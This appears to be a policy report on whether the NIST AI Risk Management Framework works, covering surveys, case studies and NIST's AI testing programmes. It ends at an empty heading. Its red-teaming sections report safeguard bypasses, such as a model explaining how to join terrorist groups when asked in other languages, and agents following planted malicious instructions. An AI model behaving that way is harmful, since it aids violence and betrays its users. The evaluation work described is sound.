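A similar number appears in *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, in which Workday, a business-software company, describes how it uses the framework. Workday writes that more than 50% of the Fortune 500 are its customers. This may be a coincidence, but anyone who finds the claim should check whether it began as a count of Workday's customers, because a company doesn't adopt the AI RMF by buying software from a supplier that uses it.

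### Confidence about audits

Schellman announced that 74% of enterprises say they are ready for an AI audit but "only 27% actually are". The 27% is the share of respondents who called their own governance programme fully mature. No auditor examined the programmes, and a programme doesn't have to be fully mature to pass an audit. Schellman sells audits, so it benefits if companies worry that they aren't ready.

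The same survey contains better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% of all respondents must have expected to pass an audit without one. That would be impossible under ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an AI policy, although Schellman's question apparently referred to "an AI compliance audit" without naming a standard.

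ISACA's poll supports the same conclusion. 56% of respondents didn't know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether it had a documented process for shutting one down. ISACA polls people who work in auditing, security and governance, who would be expected to know more about this than most staff, although some of their colleagues may know the answers.

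### Barriers and costs

Stanford HAI reports that the most common obstacles to responsible AI in McKinsey's survey were gaps in knowledge and training (59%), limited resources or budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Gradient Flow's respondents most often blamed pressure to bring products to market quickly (45% overall and 56% among technical leaders). McKinsey's published list of obstacles doesn't include speed to market, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

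Lack of knowledge was also a leading problem in the IAPP's survey, where 49% said their organisation didn't understand AI well enough and the same share said it didn't understand its compliance duties. The most common difficulty in reporting on AI governance was the lack of tangible metrics, at 61%. The AI RMF can improve an organisation's understanding, but it doesn't supply these metrics.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the cost of following the AI RMF. McKinsey asked about planned spending on responsible AI as a whole, including specialists, technical systems and legal services. Most organisations with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend under $5 million, while 41% of those with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found that 55% of respondents with an AI governance budget of $1 million to $4.9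 million considered it insufficient.

### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Interviews let people describe their work rather than respond to a survey's list of obstacles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. More than 100 of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys.

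They found that more practitioners know about responsible AI, companies have made the work more routine and professional, and use of toolkits, guidelines and documentation has grown. Some teams also talk to end users, outside experts and the people who label training data.

Each improvement has come with difficulties. Practitioners who know fairness matters may not have been trained to test for it. A company may make someone responsible for the work without giving them enough support. General guidance often doesn't fit the particular product, industry or stage of development, and it can be hard to consult outsiders meaningfully.

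Fit is a particular problem for the AI RMF because the framework covers every sector. Even with the Playbook and profiles, someone who knows an electricity company's chatbot still has to write test questions for it, such as a complaint that mentions a fallen wire halfway through.

Deng and colleagues want researchers to study tools inside organisations over longer periods, and want regulators to give more weight to substantive accountability than to procedural compliance. They also argue that the prospect of regulation can lead companies to build up their responsible-AI staff and skills.

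The review is strong evidence of what practitioners find difficult, because similar complaints recur across many companies and research methods. It is much weaker evidence of what works, because only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well, but their employer has an interest in the subject.

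### Staff who use their own AI tools

An organisation can apply the AI RMF to every system in its inventory and still miss the AI that its employees use through personal accounts. An engineer at the electricity company might paste a confidential network plan into a chatbot, and the company would have no record of it. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) reviews research on this practice.

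They counted a framework only if a document evaluated, applied, compared or implemented it in some substantive way, and ignored mere citations. By that rule, the AI RMF featured in 6 of 30 records, or 20%.

The 30 records consist of 24 research studies and 6 framework documents, including the AI RMF itself, so the 20% is a share of records, not of companies or only of studies. Bello and Hastings also chose the records from a curated collection and acknowledge that the search may not have been exhaustive. Their rule would still be valuable in a survey. Under it, an annual report would count if it described how a team used MEASURE 2.6 to stop a launch, but not if it only named the AI RMF.

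In the same paper, Bello and Hastings write that only about a quarter of the frameworks' coverage remains enforceable when employees use personal accounts. Readers could easily mistake this figure for a finding, but it is an assumption in their model, as they make clear when they set out its equations. They advise against relying on a ban alone, because employees who have no good approved tool may hide what they do. This is plausible, and the electricity company could act on it by giving its engineers an approved tool, but the model can't show how much risk that would remove.

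### Reported benefits

In McKinsey's survey, 25% of respondents said that their responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Another 20% saw no significant effect. These answers concern policies in general, so the reported reductions can't be credited to the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

The incident figures are hard to reconcile with the optimism. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident stayed at 8%. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but 8% of 500 is only about 40 organisations, so the rise could be mostly chance.

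A higher count of known incidents could be a good sign. When the electricity company began to read a sample of real chats every week, it became more likely to notice a dangerous answer, so its count could rise while its chatbot became safer. A competitor that never reads its chats could truthfully report no known incidents.

McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were more likely to get substantial financial benefits from AI, and concluded that such spending is "a key enabler" of value. The causation could just as plausibly run the other way, because a company that earns a lot from AI has more money for governance and more to lose if something goes wrong.

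### San José grades itself

Case reports give more detail than surveys. NIST collects them on a page called *Use Cases*, but says it does not validate or endorse any organisation's approach. The collection is small. Rubinlake's *NIST AI RMF Adopter* lists five examples, but three are either a template or a profile, which help people apply the framework and don't necessarily describe how anyone has used it. The other two are from San José, California, and from Workday.

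The City of San José (2023), which serves about 970,000 people, compared its existing AI governance with all 72 subcategories. It already reviewed AI purchases, assessed the impact of riskier proposals and kept a public register of algorithms. Staff graded each subcategory from 1 (no action yet) to 4 (established and constantly improving), with 3 meaning fully established.

| Function | Average grade |
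|---|---|
| Govern | 2.3 |
| Map | 2.8 |
| Measure | 1.7 |
| Manage | 2.3 |

The overall average, weighted by the number of subcategories, is about 2.2. The city could truthfully have told a survey that it used the AI RMF, although it reported that most of the work was still at an early stage or incomplete.

The City of San José attributed its low grade for Measure partly to buying most of its AI, since many of the subcategories concern technical development. This only partly excuses the grade, because a city that buys a camera system to detect cyclists can still test whether the cameras miss cyclists at night. The city seems to have recognised this, as the gaps it listed included procedures for robustness testing, stress testing, changes in performance over time, recording errors and retiring systems.

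The city planned to write a citywide AI policy, train staff, collect more feedback from users and explore a partnership with an outside organisation to evaluate its systems. The report describes no change to any particular system and gives no costs, saying only that the city would identify any necessary budget requests for 2024–2025.

San José praised the AI RMF as a comprehensive way to check its own processes, but found the exercise "overly tedious and time-consuming" and many subcategories redundant. It wanted a shorter list for everyday work.

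Some of the city's examples do not seem to match the text of AI RMF 1.0. The city complained that the difference between MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.2 was too subtle to matter, but MEASURE 1.1 concerns the choice of metrics and MEASURE 2.2 concerns evaluations that involve human subjects. The city also described MAP 5.1 as a long list of technical mechanisms and tests, while NIST's text is about the likelihood and magnitude of impacts. Staff may have worked from a different version or mixed up the numbers. Either way, some of the 72 grades may not measure what NIST intended, and readers could not tell this from the averages alone.

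### Workday, TELUS and AWS

Workday develops and uses AI. Its products include human resources software, so its choices can affect job applicants at many other companies. It took part in every stage of the AI RMF's development, then compared the framework with its existing internal controls to find areas to improve.

Workday reports mostly organisational changes. It set up an advisory board that includes its chief legal, technology and compliance officers, and clarified separate reporting lines for AI developers and the people who oversee them. It based its guidelines and product risk evaluations on the framework, wrote a questionnaire for suppliers of AI tools, and began to update the data sheets it gives customers.

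Separate reporting lines could make a difference, since a tester who reports to the head of product may find it hard to delay a launch. But Workday doesn't publish its mapping or give an example of a product it delayed, changed or withdrew. It reports no costs or measures of results, such as error rates before and after the changes. It also says it uses the AI RMF to tell customers how rigorous its governance is, so the report is partly marketing.

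TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, is a closer match for the electricity company because it deployed a generative AI tool for customer support. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, TELUS gives employees access to outside providers' models through a platform it controls, to protect the data they enter. Any employee can join a "Purple Team" that tries to find and fix weaknesses in AI tools before their release. These measures change how systems run, but the case study doesn't link them to the AI RMF or give the test results.

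The case study also says that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) certified the support tool for privacy by design. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so another body must have issued this one. A customer who wanted to rely on the certificate would need to know which body issued it and what that body examined.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a large AI supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001. In November 2024, it announced a certificate covering four services: Bedrock (which gives customers access to AI models), Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A year later, it passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. This is better evidence than a company's self-assessment because an outside auditor examined the management system and later checked it again.

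The announcement doesn't include the cost, the audit report or any measure of how the services perform. The certificate covers only the named services and how AWS manages them, so it wouldn't extend to a chatbot that the electricity company built on Bedrock.

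## Tests of AI systems by NIST and with its methods

San José's grades and AWS's certificate both use a process baseline. They show how an organisation's practices compare with what a document recommends or requires. A measured baseline requires testing several systems on the same data, scoring them with the same metric and publishing results that a buyer can compare.

The electricity company's own tests don't do this. Its chatbot gave no unsafe answers to 3,000 questions about hazards, and a neighbouring utility's chatbot might give three. But that utility would have written its own questions, and might count a vague warning as safe. To find out which chatbot is safer, someone would have to ask both the same questions and score the answers by the same rule.

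NIST has measured baselines for face recognition for more than 25 years. Its baselines for most other AI are new or experimental, and the federal centre that tests the most advanced models stopped publishing its results in 2026.

### Face recognition

NIST has tested commercial face recognition since 2000. A developer sends NIST its finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developer has never seen, such as visa photographs and police mugshots. Nobody outside NIST can use these images, so a developer can't tune its algorithm to the test.

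The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and treats the pair as one person if the score is above a threshold. It makes a false match when it pairs two different people, and a false non-match when it fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. A higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so a developer could achieve a very low rate of either error by allowing more of the other. NIST therefore sets every algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate, such as 1 in 100,000, and compares their false non-match rates.

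How much each error matters depends on the use. At a border gate, a false non-match sends a traveller to an officer, while a false match could let someone in on another person's passport. In a police search, the software compares one photograph with a whole database, so a larger database produces more false matches. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of a million people would return about ten false matches.

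The tests have recorded large improvements. In 2018, NIST reported that the best software failed in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. Those figures are old, and NIST updates its results as developers submit new algorithms, so a buyer should look up the latest results for the exact product it is considering.

In its best-known result, published in 2019, NIST found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces when comparing two photographs. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. A hundredfold difference would raise a false match rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If everyone in the database belonged to the group with the higher rate, the police search would then turn up about a thousand wrong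 people instead of ten.

The differences varied greatly between algorithms. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, and NIST detected no difference in false matches for some of the software that searches databases. Buyers could therefore choose a less biased product, which they couldn't have done by reading developers' fairness policies.

US Customs and Border Protection compares travellers' faces with passport and visa photographs. When members of Congress asked about bias, the agency cited NIST's results for its supplier, NEC. Those results are good evidence about the algorithm NEC submitted but weaker evidence about what happens at an airport, which also depends on the version installed, the match threshold, the cameras and the officers. NIST does not set a pass mark, so the agency still has to decide how many errors it will accept.

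### The AI Technology Evaluation

On 24 July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which extends this approach to other kinds of AI. Some participants supply data that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it, and others supply models. NIST (2026) runs every model on the same data and plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty.

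The secret data is mainly meant to prevent contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions. If a model has memorized the answers to 200 of a test's 1,000 questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly, it will score 68%, although it would score only 60% on new questions. Many public benchmarks have been online for years, so a buyer can't easily tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

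NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the programme's first three tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme launched with results from only one model, so models could not yet be compared. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, but the timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

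The electricity company could offer its drone photographs of insulators as a dataset. If NIST accepted them, the company would learn how well leading models find cracks without running the tests itself. It would still need to check the engineers' labels carefully, since outsiders who can't see the photographs can't point out labeling mistakes.

NIST warns users not to expect a system that scores well on one task to perform similarly on new data and tasks, though it says that some generalisation might become possible once there are many more of them. Taking part is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away, and the leaderboard may make the industry look better than it is.

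### The TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST has drafted a method that organisations can use to design their own tests for cases that leaderboards are unlikely to cover, such as how a particular utility's chatbot handles complaints about refunds. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), came out on 7 August 2026, and the comment period ended on 6 October. The name combines TEVV with "athlon", as in decathlon, because a system goes through several events.

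The method has four stages, which the consultant Marks (2026) lists in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The following example uses invented figures to show how the electricity company might use them.

1. **Articulate and organise.** The company writes down what it needs to learn. It wants to know whether the chatbot notices a hazard that a customer mentions in passing, and whether it does so equally well in English and Spanish.
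2. **Define and construct.** The company designs the tests. In NIST's terms, these consist of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to whatever the organisation wants to measure. An Event might be a day on which call-centre staff pose as customers, a Tool might be a scoring sheet, and a Block might be the chatbot's recognition of hazards.
3. **Apply and measure.** The staff hold 200 chats in each language, and every chat mentions a hazard. The chatbot misses one hazard in English and six in Spanish.
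4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** The company works out what the results mean. Six against one looks bad for Spanish, but if the chatbot were equally good in both languages, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in eight. The company decides to hold more Spanish chats before it draws a conclusion.

Companies could easily neglect the last stage. Marks, who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, has found that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He welcomes NIST's reference to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the electricity company rewarded its engineers for the number of hazards the chatbot recognised, they might make it treat every message as an emergency.

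Marks considers the lack of a standard set of tests a strength, because AI systems and their uses vary so much. This flexibility suits a company that wants to understand its own system, but it is less helpful to a customer comparing two suppliers, since each supplier can choose different goals, tests and measures. Following the TEVV-Athlon produces measurements, but the baseline it provides is still a process rather than a standard set of tests.

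### The ARIA pilot

NIST tried out some of these ideas in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report on the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and NIST chose three harmless tasks to stand in for more serious risks.

| Task | What the application had to do | Risk it stood for |
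|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits a person's diet and preferences | Harm from personalisation, such as bias |
| Pathfinder | Help to plan a trip | Confident false statements |

Each application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it as ordinary customers would. An application could fail by withholding permitted information or releasing forbidden information, so a TV assistant that refused every question would have failed.

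The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the red teaming online in September and October 2024. Any adult resident of the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the organisers and others.

Seven annotators then assessed 508 conversations. Their initial answers on whether an application had broken a rule were "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (NIST, 2025, appendices). They couldn't decide in 15% of these answers, even with rules as simple as "don't reveal the ending". In a smaller set of calibrated answers, 49 of 267 (18%) were "yes". More than one annotator could assess the same conversation, so neither set gives the share of conversations in which an application failed.

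NIST combined the annotators' answers and the testers' opinions into a risk score from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. It published three examples.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score is the highest of the three test scores. This is cautious because good results in two tests can't offset a bad one in the third, but it makes the Meal Planner's score depend entirely on model testing. That test had only eight prompts, including requests for barbecue food for someone with coeliac disease and for burgers "the more raw, the better". Averaging the three scores would have given the Meal Planner 4.2 instead of 6.3.

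The pilot tested NIST's method more than it tested the applications. NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications are meaningless because each had a different task, so the scores don't show that the travel application is safer than the meal planner. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, adds that the pilot scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

It is also hard to know how well the stand-in tasks represent real risks. An application that withholds the ending of a TV series may still reveal a customer's address, and nobody could responsibly test the most dangerous subjects with hundreds of volunteers. ARIA's lead told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that the programme was for research, not oversight or certification. NIST continued the work in September 2026 with a planning manual for ARIA-style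 evaluations.

### The unpublished red-team exercise

On 24–26 October 2024, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner tested NIST's risk categories more directly at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Kennedy and colleagues don't name the partner, but The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of a WIRED magazine investigation, identifies the event as part of NIST's ARIA programme.

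The organisers chose the red team from the 30 people with the highest scores in the online event. (The Decoder reports about 40 participants.) They worked in two teams to test Meta's Llama model, Anote's AI platform, Synthesia's video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Their job was to make the systems misbehave in six of the risk categories from the Generative AI Profile and to judge how useful those categories were for the testing.

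They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some asked Llama in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu how to join terrorist groups, and it explained. Others got systems to reveal personal data or give advice on cyberattacks. The electricity company's chatbot had a milder language problem, misunderstanding a question in Spanish.

The 139 successes show that the safeguards had many gaps, but they don't give an error rate. To interpret the count, a reader would need to know how many attempts the teams made, how serious each success was, and how they were divided among the four companies. Ten skilled people with another week would probably have found more.

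Participants found some of the categories too vague to use, according to The Decoder. Two testers could reasonably disagree about whether a conversation counts as "Human-AI configuration", which includes both trusting a system too much and avoiding it needlessly. Kennedy and colleagues mention a more general criticism, that popular lists of harms are too broad for most tests and need adapting to the place and culture where people will use a system. Even so, the profile's categories gave the teams a plan for finding 139 weaknesses.

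The report on the exercise never came out. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and noted that the timing was January 2025, when President Trump took office. Several people told WIRED that officials had withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the reason remains an allegation by people close to the work.

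Without the delay, other companies that built products on Llama in early 2025 could have learned of the language weakness and tested for it. The administration's own AI Action Plan later called for the same kind of red teaming.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as CAISSI was then called, published some tests of working models. The most extensive was a September 2025 evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, using weights that anyone could download.

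The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

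These results can be compared with each other, which is rarely true of companies' own reports. If the electricity company were choosing a model for its refund agent, the figures would be a good reason to test especially thoroughly whether DeepSeek's models follow planted instructions. But a factor of 12 could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 60% compared with 5%, and the company would need the underlying rates to estimate how much money it might lose.

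There are several objections to the evaluation. The bare model's results may overstate the risk of a finished product if the company running the model adds its own filters. Outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks but not the private ones. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. None of this shows that the measurements are wrong, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by small choices of method. The objections are a reason to run the same tests on American models and publicize the results as widely.

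CAISI published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. A month later, its public reports stopped.

### Measuring uplift

CAISSI still publishes guidance on how to test AI systems. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, and is taking comments until 22 February. An earlier NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests that a computer can run and score by itself.

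Unlike a benchmark, which compares models with each other, an uplift study compares people who have a model with people who don't. This is closer to what a government wants to know about weapons or cyberattacks. A model might answer every question in a biology exam and still add little to what a determined person could find with a search engine. A lower-scoring model might help more if it is very good at noticing a beginner's mistakes.

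Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 volunteers into two equal groups and give them a difficult but harmless laboratory task. With the model, 30 of 100 finish it, and without the model, 20 of 100 do. The uplift is 10 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points, so the model may have made no difference at all, or it may have doubled the success rate. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the researchers would need about 570 people in each group.

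Such a study is expensive and slow, and developers may have replaced the model before the study ends. The choice of volunteers affects the result, because a model may help students a great deal but experts hardly at all. As in ARIA, the harmless task also has to resemble the dangerous one. Common guidance could at least get researchers to report these choices in the same way, so that readers can tell whether two uplift studies measured the same thing.

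### CAISSI's money and independence

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

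It is also unclear who is in charge of CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

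Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Independence matters more to someone who wants to use the centre's results as a baseline, since a larger budget is of little use to the public if the government doesn't release them.

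### The case for secret tests

The public reports stopped soon after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order created a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Any model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as concern about national security grew.

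The security argument is reasonable but limited. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking ability to learn which model to use and which methods work. A developer that knew the threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepts that the National Security Agency (NSA) should have a large part in this work. But in a letter, he asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

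Under the order, the director of the NSA can both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that this gives nobody outside the chance to catch a mistake. She proposes that research centres that already work for the Defense Department assess the evaluations, while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would add time and cost, but it would allow an outside check without publishing anything sensitive.

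On 3 August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, as Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records, and the government soon released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus considered this only a very partial disclosure (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

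In its face recognition tests, NIST keeps the photographs secret but publishes the metrics, the method and every algorithm's results. A government tester could make a similar compromise by keeping its hacking tasks and thresholds secret while publishing who runs the tests, which kinds of ability they cover, and how it checks its own work. Some scores might also have to stay secret, although developers often publish their own figures on hacking when they release a model.

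Without any of this, the electricity company can't use the White House framework as a baseline. Its supplier might truthfully say that its model has been through federal testing, but the company couldn't find out what the government tested or how the model performed.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could make the tests compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

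The proposals differ in how much power they would give the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

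Under a compulsory system, a developer could no longer avoid a bad result by declining to take part, as it can with AITE. A regulator would also need far more staff than $10 million a year can pay for. Buyers such as the electricity company would learn much more if the regulator published its results, because approval alone would show only that a model had met the government's limit. It would not show how the model compares with other approved models or whether it detects a mention of a fallen wire in a billing complaint.

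## Studies of whether following a framework reduces harm

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek compared models, but researchers would have to compare organisations to learn whether the AI RMF reduces harm. They would need organisations that follow the framework and others that don't, running similar systems for similar customers, and would have to count harm the same way in both groups. If the electricity company followed the AI RMF, a neighbouring utility didn't, and the company's chatbot gave fewer dangerous answers, that would be one small piece of evidence, and a hundred such pairs would be enough for a study.

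Nobody appears to have published a study of whether following the AI RMF reduces harm. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short section of the framework, NIST left evaluations of effectiveness to "future NIST activities". NIST also lists the subject among the top priorities in its roadmap for the framework and plans to involve experts in programme evaluation, but its own work on the roadmap depends on its resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews research on general-purpose AI, found that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management in general "remains limited".

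Researchers have studied indirectly whether following the framework reduces harm. They have looked for traces of it in reports of AI failures, simulated its use at a lender, and measured what happened when companies adopted older standards for safety, quality and the environment.

### Looking for the framework in incident reports

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used keywords to search reports of 480 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for signs that organisations had done what the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and the EU's data-protection law call for. In 57.5% of incidents, someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Only 9.4% showed signs of continuous monitoring.

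Their most striking result concerns the 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring. Of these, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that organisations with internal monitoring may simply be better run. A more basic problem is that they used the method of detection to help decide whether an incident complied with the rule, so some of the gap comes from how they coded the incidents. The rule also doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so none of these organisations could have broken it.

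The labels for the AI RMF are also unreliable. The study treats MANAGE 3 as communication and MANAGE 4 as withdrawing a system, but in NIST's text MANAGE 3 covers third-party risks and MANAGE 2.4 covers switching a system off.

The main difficulty, which better coding wouldn't solve, is that every case in the database is a failure. Suppose that 10 of 100 incidents happened at organisations that follow the AI RMF. That would be twice their share if those organisations run 5% of all AI systems, but a third of their share if they run 30%. The database doesn't record how many systems worked, so nobody can tell which is true.

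### A simulated lender

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) studied an earlier step than harm reduction: whether people in different jobs could turn the AI RMF into decisions that change how a system is used. They used the language model GPT-5.5, rather than human subjects, to play four employees of a consumer lender: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner.

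Each simulated employee dealt with two AI systems. One was an underwriting model that scores the risk of a loan. The other was a copilot, a language model that helps a human underwriter with the work. For each system there were three hard cases:

- a borderline decision against an applicant, with a weak justification;
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with no clear source and nobody clearly accountable;
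- staff who had begun to rely on the system too much and to use it in unintended ways.

GPT-5.5 responded five times to each of the 24 combinations of four roles, two systems and three cases, for a total of 120 responses. Every prompt supplied the AI RMF and asked the employee to apply it, describe who had the authority to act, connect the response to risk and identify its limits. A language model then scored the responses separately.

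The scoring relies on two ideas. One is Structural Fit, which measures whether the framework is aimed at the right object. It is the average of three components, each scored from 0 to 2, and only an average of 2 counts as full fit. The first component is whether the system's purpose is clear. The second, "Closure", is whether the system's actual use stays close enough to its intended use for anyone to evaluate it. The third, "Boundary Containment", is whether the sources of risk, the evidence and the power to correct problems are all within reach of the people governing the system.

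Governance Translatability measures whether work based on the framework leads to action in the organisation. It has four components: turning the text into tasks for one's own role, identifying who is responsible for what, making the result useful to people at other levels, and reaching someone with the authority to act, whose decision then comes back to the staff who must carry it out. The score is the lowest of the four, because one missing step can stop the whole process. Suppose a middle manager gets 2 for each of the first three components but 0 for the last, having no route to anyone who can suspend the copilot. The average would be 1.5 even though nothing would happen to the copilot, so the minimum of 0 describes the situation better.

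The scorer also judged whether each response had "governance value", meaning that it improved the organisation's ability to do things such as notice, decide about or correct a problem. A response earned credit for risk reduction only if it also gave a concrete mechanism that would plausibly make harm less likely or less serious.

All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the text into tasks and identifying who was responsible. They differed in the later steps, as these counts of strong responses show.

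| Role (30 responses each) | Useful to other levels | Connected to authority | Governance Translatability | Governance value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Line executive | 23 | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System owner | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute the pattern to executives' authority to accept a risk, pay for a correction or stop the use of a system. They don't conclude that executives reason better. System owners are closer to the work and may see a problem first, but they often can't do anything about it.

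The type of system made little difference to governance value but a large difference to fit and risk reduction.

| Result (60 responses for each system) | Underwriting model | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Structural Fit | 60 | 33 |
| Governance value | 27 | 30 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 | 5 |

The underwriting model produces scores that staff can compare with a threshold, and its errors are fairly easy to trace. The copilot may influence which facts an underwriter notices or how she explains a refusal, so the risk lies partly in her work. Among the copilot responses that had governance value, 5 of the 11 with full fit also earned credit for risk reduction, compared with none of the 19 without full fit.

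The apparent lending disparity led to governance value most often, in 28 of 40 responses, probably because it raised familiar legal concerns. Overreliance did so in only 13. When the overreliance involved the copilot, 16 of 20 responses had full fit, but none earned credit for risk reduction. The simulated staff could see that the copilot's role had drifted but had no convincing way to correct it.

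### How much weight the simulation can bear

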